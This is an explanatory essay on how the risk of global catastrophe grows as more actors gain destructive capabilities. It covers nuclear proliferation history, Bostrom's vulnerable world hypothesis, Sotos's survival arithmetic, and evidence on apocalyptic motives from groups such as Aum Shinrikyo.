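# Governance risks when many actors gain the power to cause catastrophic harm

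## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A few technologies allow a single state, organisation or person to do as much harm as a world war, or more. Nuclear weapons are the established example, and engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are often named as the next. People who study such technologies have long argued that the more independent actors have the means to cause a global catastrophe, the more likely it is that at least one of them will cause one, whether by intent, misjudgement or accident.

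That sentence contains three quantities: how many actors hold the capability, how likely each is to use it in a given year, and how bad the result would be. The claim is about the number of actors, and it follows only if likelihood and severity stay roughly steady as that number grows. They may not, since new holders might be more reckless than the old ones, or the arrival of a rival might make everyone more careful. Much of the disagreement over proliferation, meaning growth in the number of independent holders, is about how each holder will behave.

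In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts an event as a global catastrophe if it kills 15 per cent of humanity, cuts world output by more than half for over a decade, or does equally serious harm. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half as large a share of the population. An existential catastrophe would be worse still, because it means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic measures, and most people would accept such measures to prevent something well short of extinction.

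An actor here is any state, firm, institution, group or person that decides for itself whether to use the capability. The number of actors depends on whether one counts states or the people within them. Bostrom puts the number of nuclear-armed states at nine, but many more people within a single state may be physically able to launch a weapon. During the August 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

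The problem also depends on whether this power spreads to states, firms or individuals. There are about two hundred states, which can sign treaties and have territory that an enemy can threaten. Governments can license and inspect firms. Bostrom suggests, for instance, having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that fewer people own the machines. There are billions of individuals, who don't sign treaties, and some would not be deterred by any punishment.

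### The early history of the idea

In 1945 the United States was the only nuclear power. The Soviet Union followed in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and American intelligence analysts began to ask which would be the "4th country". France became the fourth in 1960. Analysts then began to think in terms of an "Nth country problem", since any number of states might come next (National Security Archive, 2025).

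At about the same time, the English novelist C. P. Snow put the worry in statistical form in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. Snow had trained as a chemist and spent twenty years as a government official. He argued that if enough states made enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness, and that the cause did not matter. This is more or less the modern claim. Snow also called it a certainty that, without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, China and several other states would have bombs within six years and some of those bombs would go off within ten.

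China did test a bomb in 1964, but the disaster never came. Snow's condition did not strictly hold, because a partial test ban was agreed in 1963. The larger fault in his reasoning is that, even if bombs in enough hands must eventually go off, nobody can say when without knowing how likely each holder is to use them, and Snow had no figure for that.

US President John F. Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He worried because war had been more common than peace and peoples were strongly reluctant to accept defeat. This implies that an ordinary government losing an ordinary war might use nuclear weapons.

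In the spring of 1964, the American weapons laboratory Livermore began an experiment to help find out how hard it would be for another country to get a nuclear bomb. It assigned recent physics PhDs to design one using only unclassified literature. Three took part, and two stayed to the end. By April 1967 they had a plutonium design ready for a "hypothetical test". James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, later told one of them that it would have worked, with a yield of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

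So a few able people with a library could learn how to design a bomb, but they could not build one. According to the National Security Archive, the project estimated that making 50 kilograms of plutonium would require a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, typically costing $60 million, plus several hundred staff and about $10 million a year to run them. Frank also doubted that a design on paper conveys the practical skill needed to build a bomb. He did not think just any three physicists could have produced even the design, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs.

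A catastrophic capability is the full practical means to cause harm on a global scale, which requires more than knowing how to design a weapon. The imaginary plant would have made five to ten weapons a year. That would be enough to change a small country's standing with its neighbours, but far too few to kill 1.2 billion people unless a small nuclear war drew in the large arsenals. Counts of who "could build a bomb" therefore overstate how many actors hold a catastrophic capability, sometimes by a lot.

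Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in 2000 that this gap was about to close. The central point of his *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", was that accidents and abuses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups" (quoted in a news report carried at the time by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy). The Register (2000) reported that he ranked these technologies above the last century's weapons of mass destruction because they do not require massive installations. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" (quoted in Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*). The phrase assumes that, for these technologies, knowing how to cause mass destruction is nearly the same as being able to. That has never been true of nuclear weapons, and it has to be checked separately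 for each technology.

In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, the cosmologist Martin Rees (2003) argued that if there were "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", one person's irrational act or mistake could kill everyone. He immediately added, in a passage less often repeated, that the world may never reach that point because it is too unstable, like a very high house of cards. He expected smaller disasters sooner. Millions of people would be able to cause events as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the day, and the knowledge that nobody could prevent the next one might corrode society until it regressed. In his book of the same year, Rees put the odds that our present civilisation would survive the century at "no better than 50-50", a much-quoted forecast that the South China Morning Post gives in full. The forecast is about the survival of civilisation,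 not of the species, and Rees based it on many kinds of danger, including destructive individuals.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that many authors had discussed the idea before Bostrom, but that Bostrom's was the first in-depth analysis he knew of.

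In its exact form the hypothesis is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out illegal acts, including acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
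- Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems and protecting global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. There is a large population of actors, both people and states, with a wide and recognisably human range of motives. Many act substantially from self-interest. A few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

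The "unless" makes the hypothesis a conditional claim rather than a prediction of doom, and Bostrom spends much of the paper on ways to avoid that outcome. The most contentious is surveillance of everyone. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen uses "Friendly World Hypothesis" for roughly the opposite view, that humanity is extremely unlikely to discover capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if it keeps governing itself as it does now. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a scale, with many positions between them.

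Bostrom's main illustration of the hypothesis is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what Szilard could have done if, instead, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

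He could try to keep the secret, but to persuade colleagues to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, and any of them could leak it. A government might ban nuclear physics, but the dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason and some would guess right. Physicists abroad would also discover it independently. In the optimistic version, once the secret was out, the authorities would confiscate ingredients such as glass and batteries and impose harsh punishments and constant searches, while extortionists, nihilists and curious people blew up cities. In the pessimistic version, societies break into warring factions, and the destruction stops only when nobody is left who can assemble a bomb from the ruins. Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard".

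In this imagined world, anyone who knows how to build the weapon can build it, because the materials are already in every house. The weapon designed in the Livermore experiment would still have required a reactor to produce its material.

A thought experiment can show that nothing obvious rules out such a technology, though not that one exists. Nielsen calculates that at about five cents a kilowatt-hour, the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost on the order of $50,000 as electricity. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money. That expense came from particular facts about fissile material, and no general law makes great destruction expensive. Nielsen also considers the objection that anything so easy would already have happened by chance. He finds it weak because natural processes are undirected and have produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements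 of matter, whereas a person who understands the physics can look for the dangerous ones.

He also gives a reason not to treat vulnerability as a fixed property of the universe, which is that whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets. Bostrom allows for this too, since in his account a vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous method and closes if a reasonably affordable defence appears.

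### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is the model for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. The less destructive the technology, the easier it must be to use to qualify. Civilisation might not count as vulnerable if a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, since most cities would probably survive. It would certainly count as vulnerable if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release.

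This type depends on the power spreading very widely. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. That is a guess, and the evidence on motives needs its own examination. Assuming one in a million, the chance of finding even one such person among ten randomly chosen holders is about one in 100,000, while eight billion people would include about 8,000 of them. They would not need to coordinate, since a few hundred people who each destroyed a city would be enough.

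A Type-2a vulnerability can arise with only two states and no unusual motives. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and hit back, largely because submarines were so hard to find, and many strategists credit this with keeping the Cold War stable. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have destroyed the other side and come through relatively unharmed, so each would have had reason to strike before the other did. The motive is ordinary fear rather than the apocalyptic hatred in "easy nukes", and keeping the technology from everyone else would not remove the danger.

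Type-2b also involves many actors, but the claim about proliferation does not cover it. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. Many actors each do slight damage because they have an incentive to, and the total is devastating. No single actor has the power to cause a catastrophe, so there is no group of dangerous actors to keep small.

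A single well-meaning actor can cause a Type-0 catastrophe. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. If the error had been in the earlier calculation instead, the first nuclear test would have been a global catastrophe. Bostrom's clearer example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. He reserves Type-0 for bad luck of this kind, where even well-coordinated actors would have chosen to go ahead. If actors go ahead because they fear that a rival will, the case is Type-2a.

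One technology can be dangerous in more than one of these ways. Bostrom notes that a leading AI developer in a race might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. This is a Type-2a problem, and it can arise with only two laboratories. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists the misuse of AI by small actors, mainly for biological and cyber weapons, separately from its misuse by large actors, which could end in global totalitarianism. Restricting access to a few holders would help prevent misuse by small actors but not by large ones.

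## How fast does the danger grow as actors are added?

C. P. Snow's forecast lacked a figure for how likely each holder was to use a bomb. Given such a figure, arithmetic is enough to work out how the danger grows as holders are added. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, does this in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), using a model he first built to estimate how long technical civilisations last.

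Suppose that E actors can each end civilisation. Each has the same probability P of doing so in any one year, P never changes, and nothing that one actor does affects another. A single actor gets through a year without triggering the end with probability 1 − P. To find the chance that all E actors get through it, multiply 1 − P by itself E times. Over y years the multiplication runs E × y times:

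chance of surviving to year y = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The median survival time is the year in which this chance reaches one half. Setting the expression equal to 0.5, taking logarithms and solving for y gives:

median = ln 0.5 ÷ (E × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.69 ÷ (EP)

The approximation on the right works because ln(1 − P) is close to −P when P is small. Even at P = 0.1 the error is only about 5 per cent. The product EP is roughly the total hazard, meaning the chance per year that somebody triggers the catastrophe. Doubling either the number of actors or the risk from each therefore halves the median.

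If, purely for illustration, P is one in 1,000, the median time before civilisation ends is about 346 years with two actors and 77 with nine. Either count could arguably describe nuclear weapons, since Bostrom counted nine nuclear-armed states, while Sotos counts only two people who could set off a global catastrophe with such weapons. With nine actors, civilisation has a nearly 9 per cent chance of ending in the first ten years and a one in four chance of lasting more than 150, so the median should not be read as a predicted date.

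A large group of people can be dangerous even if each of them is very trustworthy. If 10,000 people each have a one in ten million chance per year of causing the catastrophe, together they pose the same risk as a single actor with a one in 1,000 chance per year. The accumulated risk reaches 1 per cent in about ten years.

### How many people could do it?

To estimate E for biotechnology, Sotos searched the biomedical database PubMed and found that about 180,000 people had written five or more papers between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. If each of them had a one in a million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median time until one of them did so would be less than four years.

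This counts people who might be competent to start, who may still be far from having the full practical means. Five papers on genetic techniques could be about crops or tumours, and an author may have contributed only the statistics. The count also misses skilled people who never publish. The Livermore physicists had a workable bomb design but no plutonium, and a geneticist with an idea for a pathogen could be just as far from having the pathogen itself. Possibly nobody can design such a pathogen yet, in which case E is zero. Sotos calls his discussion "necessarily speculative", though he thinks one in a million is probably too low for people who do know how to collapse civilisation.

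Sotos also counts potential attackers by wealth, in case an attack would require hiring scientists and buying equipment on a large scale. He makes three guesses at the cost and looks up how many people and families had that much money in 2021. For comparison, the 2020 budget of the US National Institutes of Health was $42 billion. His lowest guess, $1 billion, matches the opinion of a molecular geneticist he knew in 2014, who thought that sum would let someone with their own training kill 95 per cent of humanity. Sotos gives no calculation to support this one person's opinion.

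| Who counts as an actor | Number | Chance of catastrophe per year if P is one in a million | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and families with $50 billion | about 24 | 0.0024% | about 29,000 years |
| People and families with $10 billion | 228 | 0.023% | about 3,000 years |
| People and families with $1 billion | 2,755 | 0.28% | about 250 years |
| Authors of five or more papers on genetic techniques | about 180,000 | 16% | just under 4 years |

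The largest count is 7,500 times the smallest, and the formula doesn't determine which to use. Counting billionaires is also a problem because a rich person without the skill must recruit people who have it, and any of them might refuse, talk or go to the police. The risk of exposure grows with each recruit, just as the risk of catastrophe grows with each independent actor, so a plot that needs many people is fragile. If each recruit has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody does is about 35 per cent with ten recruits and about half of one per cent with fifty.

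Another approach is to estimate the total risk from forecasters' answers, without specifying how many actors produce it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this with answers from a forecasting tournament. It assumes that nobody can yet engineer a pathogen capable of causing extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and calculates the annual risk after somebody can. The answers of the superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, imply a risk of 0.00016 per cent a year. Those of the subject experts imply 0.02286 per cent, about 140 times as much.

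If P is one in a million, the experts' figure corresponds to about 230 capable actors and the superforecasters' figure to one or two. If all 180,000 authors Sotos counts were capable, P would have to be about one in 800 million to match the experts' figure and about one in 110 billion to match the superforecasters'. The comparison is rough because Sotos includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. But the experts put the chance of a genetically engineered pandemic, whatever its outcome, at only 0.58 per cent a year and the superforecasters put it at 0.08 per cent, both far below Sotos's 16 per cent. These forecasts imply that most of the 180,000 lack the capability or that almost none would use it.

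Sotos's model also treats every successful attack as the end of civilisation, whereas most would do much less damage. The forecasts in *The Returns to Science* imply that a genetically engineered pandemic would cause extinction 0.2 per cent of the time according to the superforecasters and 3.9 per cent according to the experts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, instead uses a simple model to turn tests of what AI systems can do into expected deaths per year from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave medians close to the author's. Their ranges were wide, though, and reviewers who have just read an estimate may move their own estimates towards it.

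### When the number of actors keeps rising

The calculations so far use a fixed E. Sotos expects E to rise because specialised software lets less skilled people do work that now takes an expert, and a rise would greatly change the results.

Suppose 1,000 people have the means to cause a catastrophe today, each with a one in a million chance per year of using them. If the number of people never changed, the median time to the first catastrophe would be about 690 years. If it doubles every ten years, the median drops to less than 60 years, by which time about 50,000 people have the means. Yet the chance of a catastrophe in the first twenty years is only about 4 per cent, so two decades without one would be poor evidence that the spread was harmless. A long record without a catastrophe is most informative about a technology whose number of holders has been steady.

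### One reckless actor among many careful ones

Real actors are not equally dangerous, but the formula still works fairly well. As long as no single actor has an annual probability above about 0.1, the total hazard is close to the sum of the individual hazards. Sotos suggests simplifying the sum by counting an actor who is three times as dangerous as the rest as three ordinary actors.

He then returns to the 2,755 billionaires. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is about 250 years. If just one of them instead has a 15 per cent chance per year, the median falls to 4.2 years. (This figure uses logarithms because 15 per cent is above the limit for simple adding, which would give about 4.5.) That one person accounts for 98 per cent of the total hazard, so taking the capability away from the other 2,754 would lengthen the median by less than a month.

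Only the actors' character would matter if somebody could identify the reckless one beforehand. If nobody can, the number of actors matters too, for the same reason as with Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Suppose one person in 1,000 is as reckless as the billionaire in the example. Ten holders chosen at random have a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, and 2,755 holders have a 94 per cent chance.

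Differences between actors also weaken Sotos's argument that the technology with the most potential users dominates the overall risk, and that this technology is probably now biotechnology. His argument holds only if P is about the same for every technology. Two nuclear leaders at one in 1,000 each are as dangerous as 2,000 biologists at one in a million each. The technology with the largest product of users and risk per user dominates, so a correct count of biologists isn't enough to show that biotechnology ranks first.

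### Why later actors seem to add less

If each actor has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the first actor adds 9.5 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe within a century. The tenth adds 3.9 points and the thirtieth about half a point. The thirtieth actor makes a difference only if none of the other twenty-nine causes a catastrophe in that time, and at least one of them probably does.

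The median changes similarly. Going from two of these actors to three shortens it by about 115 years. In Sotos's example with 3,000 molecular biologists at one in a million each, adding one more shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, adding one more shortens it by less than seven hours.

Sotos concludes from this that a superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than people at almost everything, would add little to the danger if thousands of people can already end civilisation, because it would be only one more actor able to do so. He calculates that a machine with a 5 per cent chance per year of ending civilisation would be as dangerous as about 50,000 of his biologists. He argues that 50,000 people with the means to end civilisation are likelier than such a machine and would come sooner. With only 3,000 such people, however, the machine's arrival would cut civilisation's median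 survival time from 231 years to about 13. The argument holds only if the human risk is already enormous, and the forecasts above put it much lower.

Each extra actor with a one-in-1,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe cuts the remaining chance of surviving the century by about 9.5 per cent, however many came before. The thirtieth adds little to the total risk only because the chance of survival is already so low, so its small effect should not be reassuring. Efforts to limit the spread would therefore achieve the most early. Going from three actors to two raises the chance of surviving the century by almost 8 percentage points, while going from thirty to twenty-nine raises it by half a point.

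None of this applies when the total risk is low. If P is one in 100,000, ten actors together produce a risk of about 1 per cent over a century, and the tenth adds almost as much as the first.

### When nobody knows how dangerous each actor is

Nobody knows P, even roughly. Putting a best guess into the formula overstates the danger if the uncertainty is about something that affects all the actors at once.

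With nine actors over 100 years, the chance of survival is 41 per cent if P is one in 1,000 for all of them and 99 per cent if it is one in 100,000 for all of them. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 70 per cent. Putting the average P, about one in 2,000, into the formula instead gives 63 per cent. The results differ because survival falls steeply at first as P rises and then more slowly, so the dangerous case lowers the average by less than its high P would suggest.

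Uncertainty about how dangerous the actors are improves the odds of survival much more when the actors share it. If each of the nine were separately either dangerous or safe, with even odds, survival would be 64 per cent, hardly better than 63, because some of the nine would almost always be dangerous. If a single coin toss decided for all nine, there would be an even chance that none were. Some of the uncertainty about catastrophic technology is clearly shared. If a weapon turns out to be much harder to use than people feared, for example, it is harder for everyone.

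Each year without a catastrophe is also some evidence that the hazard is low. If the nine actors get through the century without one, the probability that this was the safe case rises from 50 to 71 per cent, and the estimated total hazard falls from 0.45 to 0.27 per cent a year. The estimate falls because of this evidence, even though the actors are no more careful than before. This reasoning has a known weakness for extinction, because nobody would be left to do the calculation if it had happened. It works better for a catastrophe that kills 15 per cent of humanity, since the survivors would remember it.

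The 70 per cent should not be very reassuring, because it is an average that includes a case in which disaster is more likely than not. If there is a cheap way to prepare for that case, it is probably worth taking.

### Is it only a matter of time?

In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* (2022), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that technology could reach a point where a small group can destroy the species. At that point, "the six-sigma guy can ruin it for everyone", and sooner or later will. Six sigma means six standard deviations from the average, which in a normal distribution is about one person in a billion, or about eight people in a world of eight billion.

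The "sooner or later" follows from the formula because, if P stays fixed above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as the years pass. About one civilisation in 1,000 is left after ten median lifespans, and about one in 10^24 after 80.

Catastrophe is certain eventually only if the hazard does not fall fast enough. If the total hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and never changes, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to one half in 69 years. If it instead halves every ten years, because safeguards improve or defences catch up, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 86 per cent, even though the hazard never reaches zero. "If they can, they will" is therefore a prediction that people will fail to keep reducing the risk, which may well happen but is not mathematically inevitable.

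In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), the mathematician Joshua Cooper applies this idea to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of alien civilisations although nothing seems special about our own place in the universe. He proposes that every species capable of space flight destroys itself. The computers it needs to build rockets also let it work out its own genetic chemistry almost at once. Then some individual uses that knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

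Cooper's conclusion is persuasive if the ability to take the second step passes from specialists to nearly everybody, but weak if it stops at the specialists. Suppose ten billion people had the means, and each had a one in ten million chance per year of releasing such a pathogen. We would expect about 1,000 releases in the first year. Even if only one release in 1,000 killed everyone, humanity would more likely than not be extinct within the year. If only 10,000 specialists had the means, the same rate would give one release every thousand years, and if one release in 1,000 still killed everyone, humanity would last about a million years on average.

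The word "every" is harder to defend. If one civilisation in 1,000 found a lasting way to keep its hazard near zero, almost all the civilisations still around after 80 medians would be of this kind. Cooper also discusses how humans might protect themselves, mainly in the short term. If any such protection could last, presumably some aliens would have found it too. This is a problem for his answer to the Fermi paradox, but not for the narrower worry that a species that does nothing about the danger will probably not last long.

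### Risks that grow with pairs

Some catastrophes, such as a war that neither side wanted or a first strike out of fear like the one in Bostrom's "safe first strike", come from a relationship between two actors. If each pair of actors carries a risk, the danger depends on the number of pairs, which is n(n − 1) ÷ 2 for n actors. When the number of states grows by two thirds, from nine to fifteen, the number of pairs nearly triples, from 36 to 105.

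If nine states create a total hazard of 0.36 per cent a year, that is equivalent to an annual risk of four in 10,000 for each state or one in 10,000 for each pair. The median waiting time is then about 190 years. With fifteen states and the same risk per state or per pair, it falls to about 115 years if the total risk grows with the number of states, and to 66 if it grows with the number of pairs.

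The number of pairs is an upper limit on the number of dangerous pairs, because not all pairs are hostile. The United States, Britain and France form three pairs of nuclear powers, all of them allied. A new nuclear state usually has one or two serious rivals and may have no quarrel with the other nuclear states. If each new state added one hostile pair, the number of dangerous pairs would grow only as fast as the number of states. But alliances can draw more states into a war that began between two, and counting pairs leaves that out.

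For individuals, such as a lone attacker with a pathogen, it makes more sense to count people than pairs. The 180,000 authors in PubMed make about 16 billion pairs, and nearly all of those pairs are strangers who will never have a crisis with each other.

### When actors affect one another

The assumption that actors are independent is probably the weakest part of the model, at least for states. The clearest case is deterrence, where a state may hold back because another could retaliate. A new actor then adds its own risk but may also reduce the risk from the others.

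If a tenth actor joins nine others and makes all ten equally cautious, the total hazard falls as long as each one's risk drops by more than a tenth. When a third joins two, the drop has to be more than a third. For the 3,001st, it need be only about one part in 3,000. In a large group, then, a slight change in everyone's behavior can outweigh the arrival of one more member. But it is hard to find anything that would make thousands of people more careful just because another has joined them. Two governments watch each other closely, but a biologist is unlikely to know when another biologist gains the same capability.

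Imitation has the opposite effect, because an attack can spread a method or give others the idea, raising P for many actors at once. Only attacks that fall short of extinction can be imitated, since nobody would be left to copy one that succeeded. Even a series of attacks that each did limited damage would therefore be a reason to raise the estimate of P for the largest kind.

Defences that make attempts less likely to succeed lower P for every actor at once, so whether a vaccine or filter works is one of the shared uncertainties described above. Even if defences stopped every malicious attempt, well-meaning actors would still decide separately whether some risky step is worth taking, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one misjudges it.

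Near misses can make actors safer, too. Sotos points out that the United States has spent decades building safeguards against an unauthorised nuclear launch, which have so far worked, though imperfectly. Assuming a constant P leaves out this kind of learning. But other actors benefit only if they hear what went wrong. A state that hides its accidents may become safer while its rivals still run the same risk, and a new holder may have to learn from its own accidents.

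## Who would cause a catastrophe, and why?

In Sotos's formula, P covers every reason an actor might cause a catastrophe. Some people might want one, others might sincerely believe that a disastrous act will do good, and others might release something by mistake. Each calls for different safeguards. Threats and background checks may stop some people who mean harm, but they won't stop a kind and careful scientist who has misjudged an experiment or prevent an accident caused by a faulty valve.

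### How many people want to destroy the world?

The argument for an apocalyptic residual rests on the law of large numbers. Bostrom lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as reasons somebody might destroy a city if it were easy. He thinks any randomly chosen person has a small chance of acting on one of these motives, so a large population will include some people who would. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, similarly argue that among eight billion people "at least a handful" will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems.

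This shows little more than that the number is probably above zero. Bostrom's guess works out at 8,000 people or more, far more than a handful. The two figures also describe different wishes, since a person who would blow up a city may not want to kill everybody.

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) asks who would press a "doomsday button" that kills everyone. Such a person must want to die and want everyone else to die too. That rules out nearly all states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and have their own people live in it. *Who shapes global risk*, a summary of Torres's later work, points out that rebels who want to free a country have no reason to kill its inhabitants. Torres found no notable group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's. For example, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997, but they were trying to leave the Earth and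 did not seek to kill everyone else.

This test is too strict for a global catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, which requires only 15 per cent of humanity to die. Someone who wanted to kill a billion people and rule the rest would not press the button. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, starting a worldwide war, and causing extinction as aims. Only extinction requires the attacker to die too. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small enlightened band. Its members would not have pressed the button either, though the residual is supposed to include people like them.

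Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three kinds of belief that could lead a group to want the end of humanity or civilisation:

- The world is so corrupt that someone must destroy it to make way for a better one.
- Humanity is a disease of the planet, and other species would be better off without it.
- Reducing suffering matters above everything else, so painlessly ending all life would be a kindness. (Philosophers know this as an objection to strong negative utilitarianism, and most people who discuss it are not recommending it.)

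Some researchers writing in 2023 knew of no group or individual outside government that had openly adopted the argument from suffering as a programme. On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man acted on something very close to it when he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in a suicide attack that injured four other people. According to *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025), he followed "efilism", an online offshoot of the view that having children is wrong, which holds that exterminating all conscious life would be good. He hoped to rid the planet of "the disease of life".

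He would presumably have pressed the button, but he had only a home-made bomb, which he used on a symbolic target to get attention for his beliefs. So at least one person has had the motive. Counting people who share his beliefs would still be a poor way to measure the residual, because many efilists reject violence, and the main efilist forum on Reddit banned violent speech before Reddit banned the forum.

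Official labels are not much better at identifying who would cause a global catastrophe. Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, places the bombing in a trend of attacks inspired by nihilistic ideas. Since 2025 the FBI has used the category "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who hate society and want it to collapse. But Clifford (2026), in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, shows that the category includes online extortionists, who mostly want status and sexual gratification, and neo-Nazis, who want a collapse because they expect to end up dominant. The neo-Nazis might be among those who would cause a global catastrophe, but the extortionists almost certainly aren't.

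The residual may also grow. Torres expects climate change and the loss of species to increase the number of violent environmentalists and apocalyptic movements, because people under great stress often turn to beliefs about the end of the world. This prediction is plausible but speculative.

### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

The best evidence on what such a group can do comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that grew out of a yoga studio in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that he and his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should cause it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme. It draws on interviews with key members, some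 of them on death row, by a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary.

By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology. The cult tried several times between 1990 and 1993 to attack people with biological agents but, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody. One member reportedly fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness.

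Bleek thinks Aum most likely never had any dangerous strain, and that if it had, it would probably have failed at a later step. Its members lacked the practical skill with living organisms that people learn by doing rather than by reading. When the team's study came out, Danzig said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Asahara instead decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

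Aum did succeed with a chemical weapon. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. A global catastrophe by Bostrom's measure would need about 90 million times as many deaths.

This should not be too reassuring, because Aum was badly run as well as unskilled, and a more patient group might have got further in the same five years. The cult kept changing projects, bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, and sent people to Serbia to read about earthquake machines. The authorities also did not stop the biological programme. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

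Aum's attacks also suggest that a group can attempt mass killing without every member sharing the motive. This weakens an argument by Kallenborn and Ackerman, who think that, for now, destroying humanity would take a group, and that this helps because in most cases all the members would need to share the motive. Only about a dozen people in Aum's inner circle carried out the attacks. Others staffed the production sites, and many of them probably didn't know what they were making. The inner circle had already committed murders together, which made it hard for anyone to leave or confess. The risk of exposure may therefore grow much more slowly than the number of recruits.

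Al-Qaeda, by contrast, had political and religious aims for this world. Bostrom writes that it too sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. It is not known to have obtained either. In September 2001 it killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners, and by the end of that year it had lost its safe haven in Afghanistan, which must have disrupted any weapons work there. Torres does not think al-Qaeda would have pressed the doomsday button, but nobody knows how many deaths it would have considered too many. A group outside the residual can therefore still want weapons of mass destruction, though one that hopes to govern the survivors has a reason to avoid weapons that would spread harm to its own supporters.

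*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after the subway attack, several senior American politicians and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. The predicted attack did not happen. Like Snow, they had good evidence that someone might want to carry out such an attack, but very little evidence about whether anyone could.

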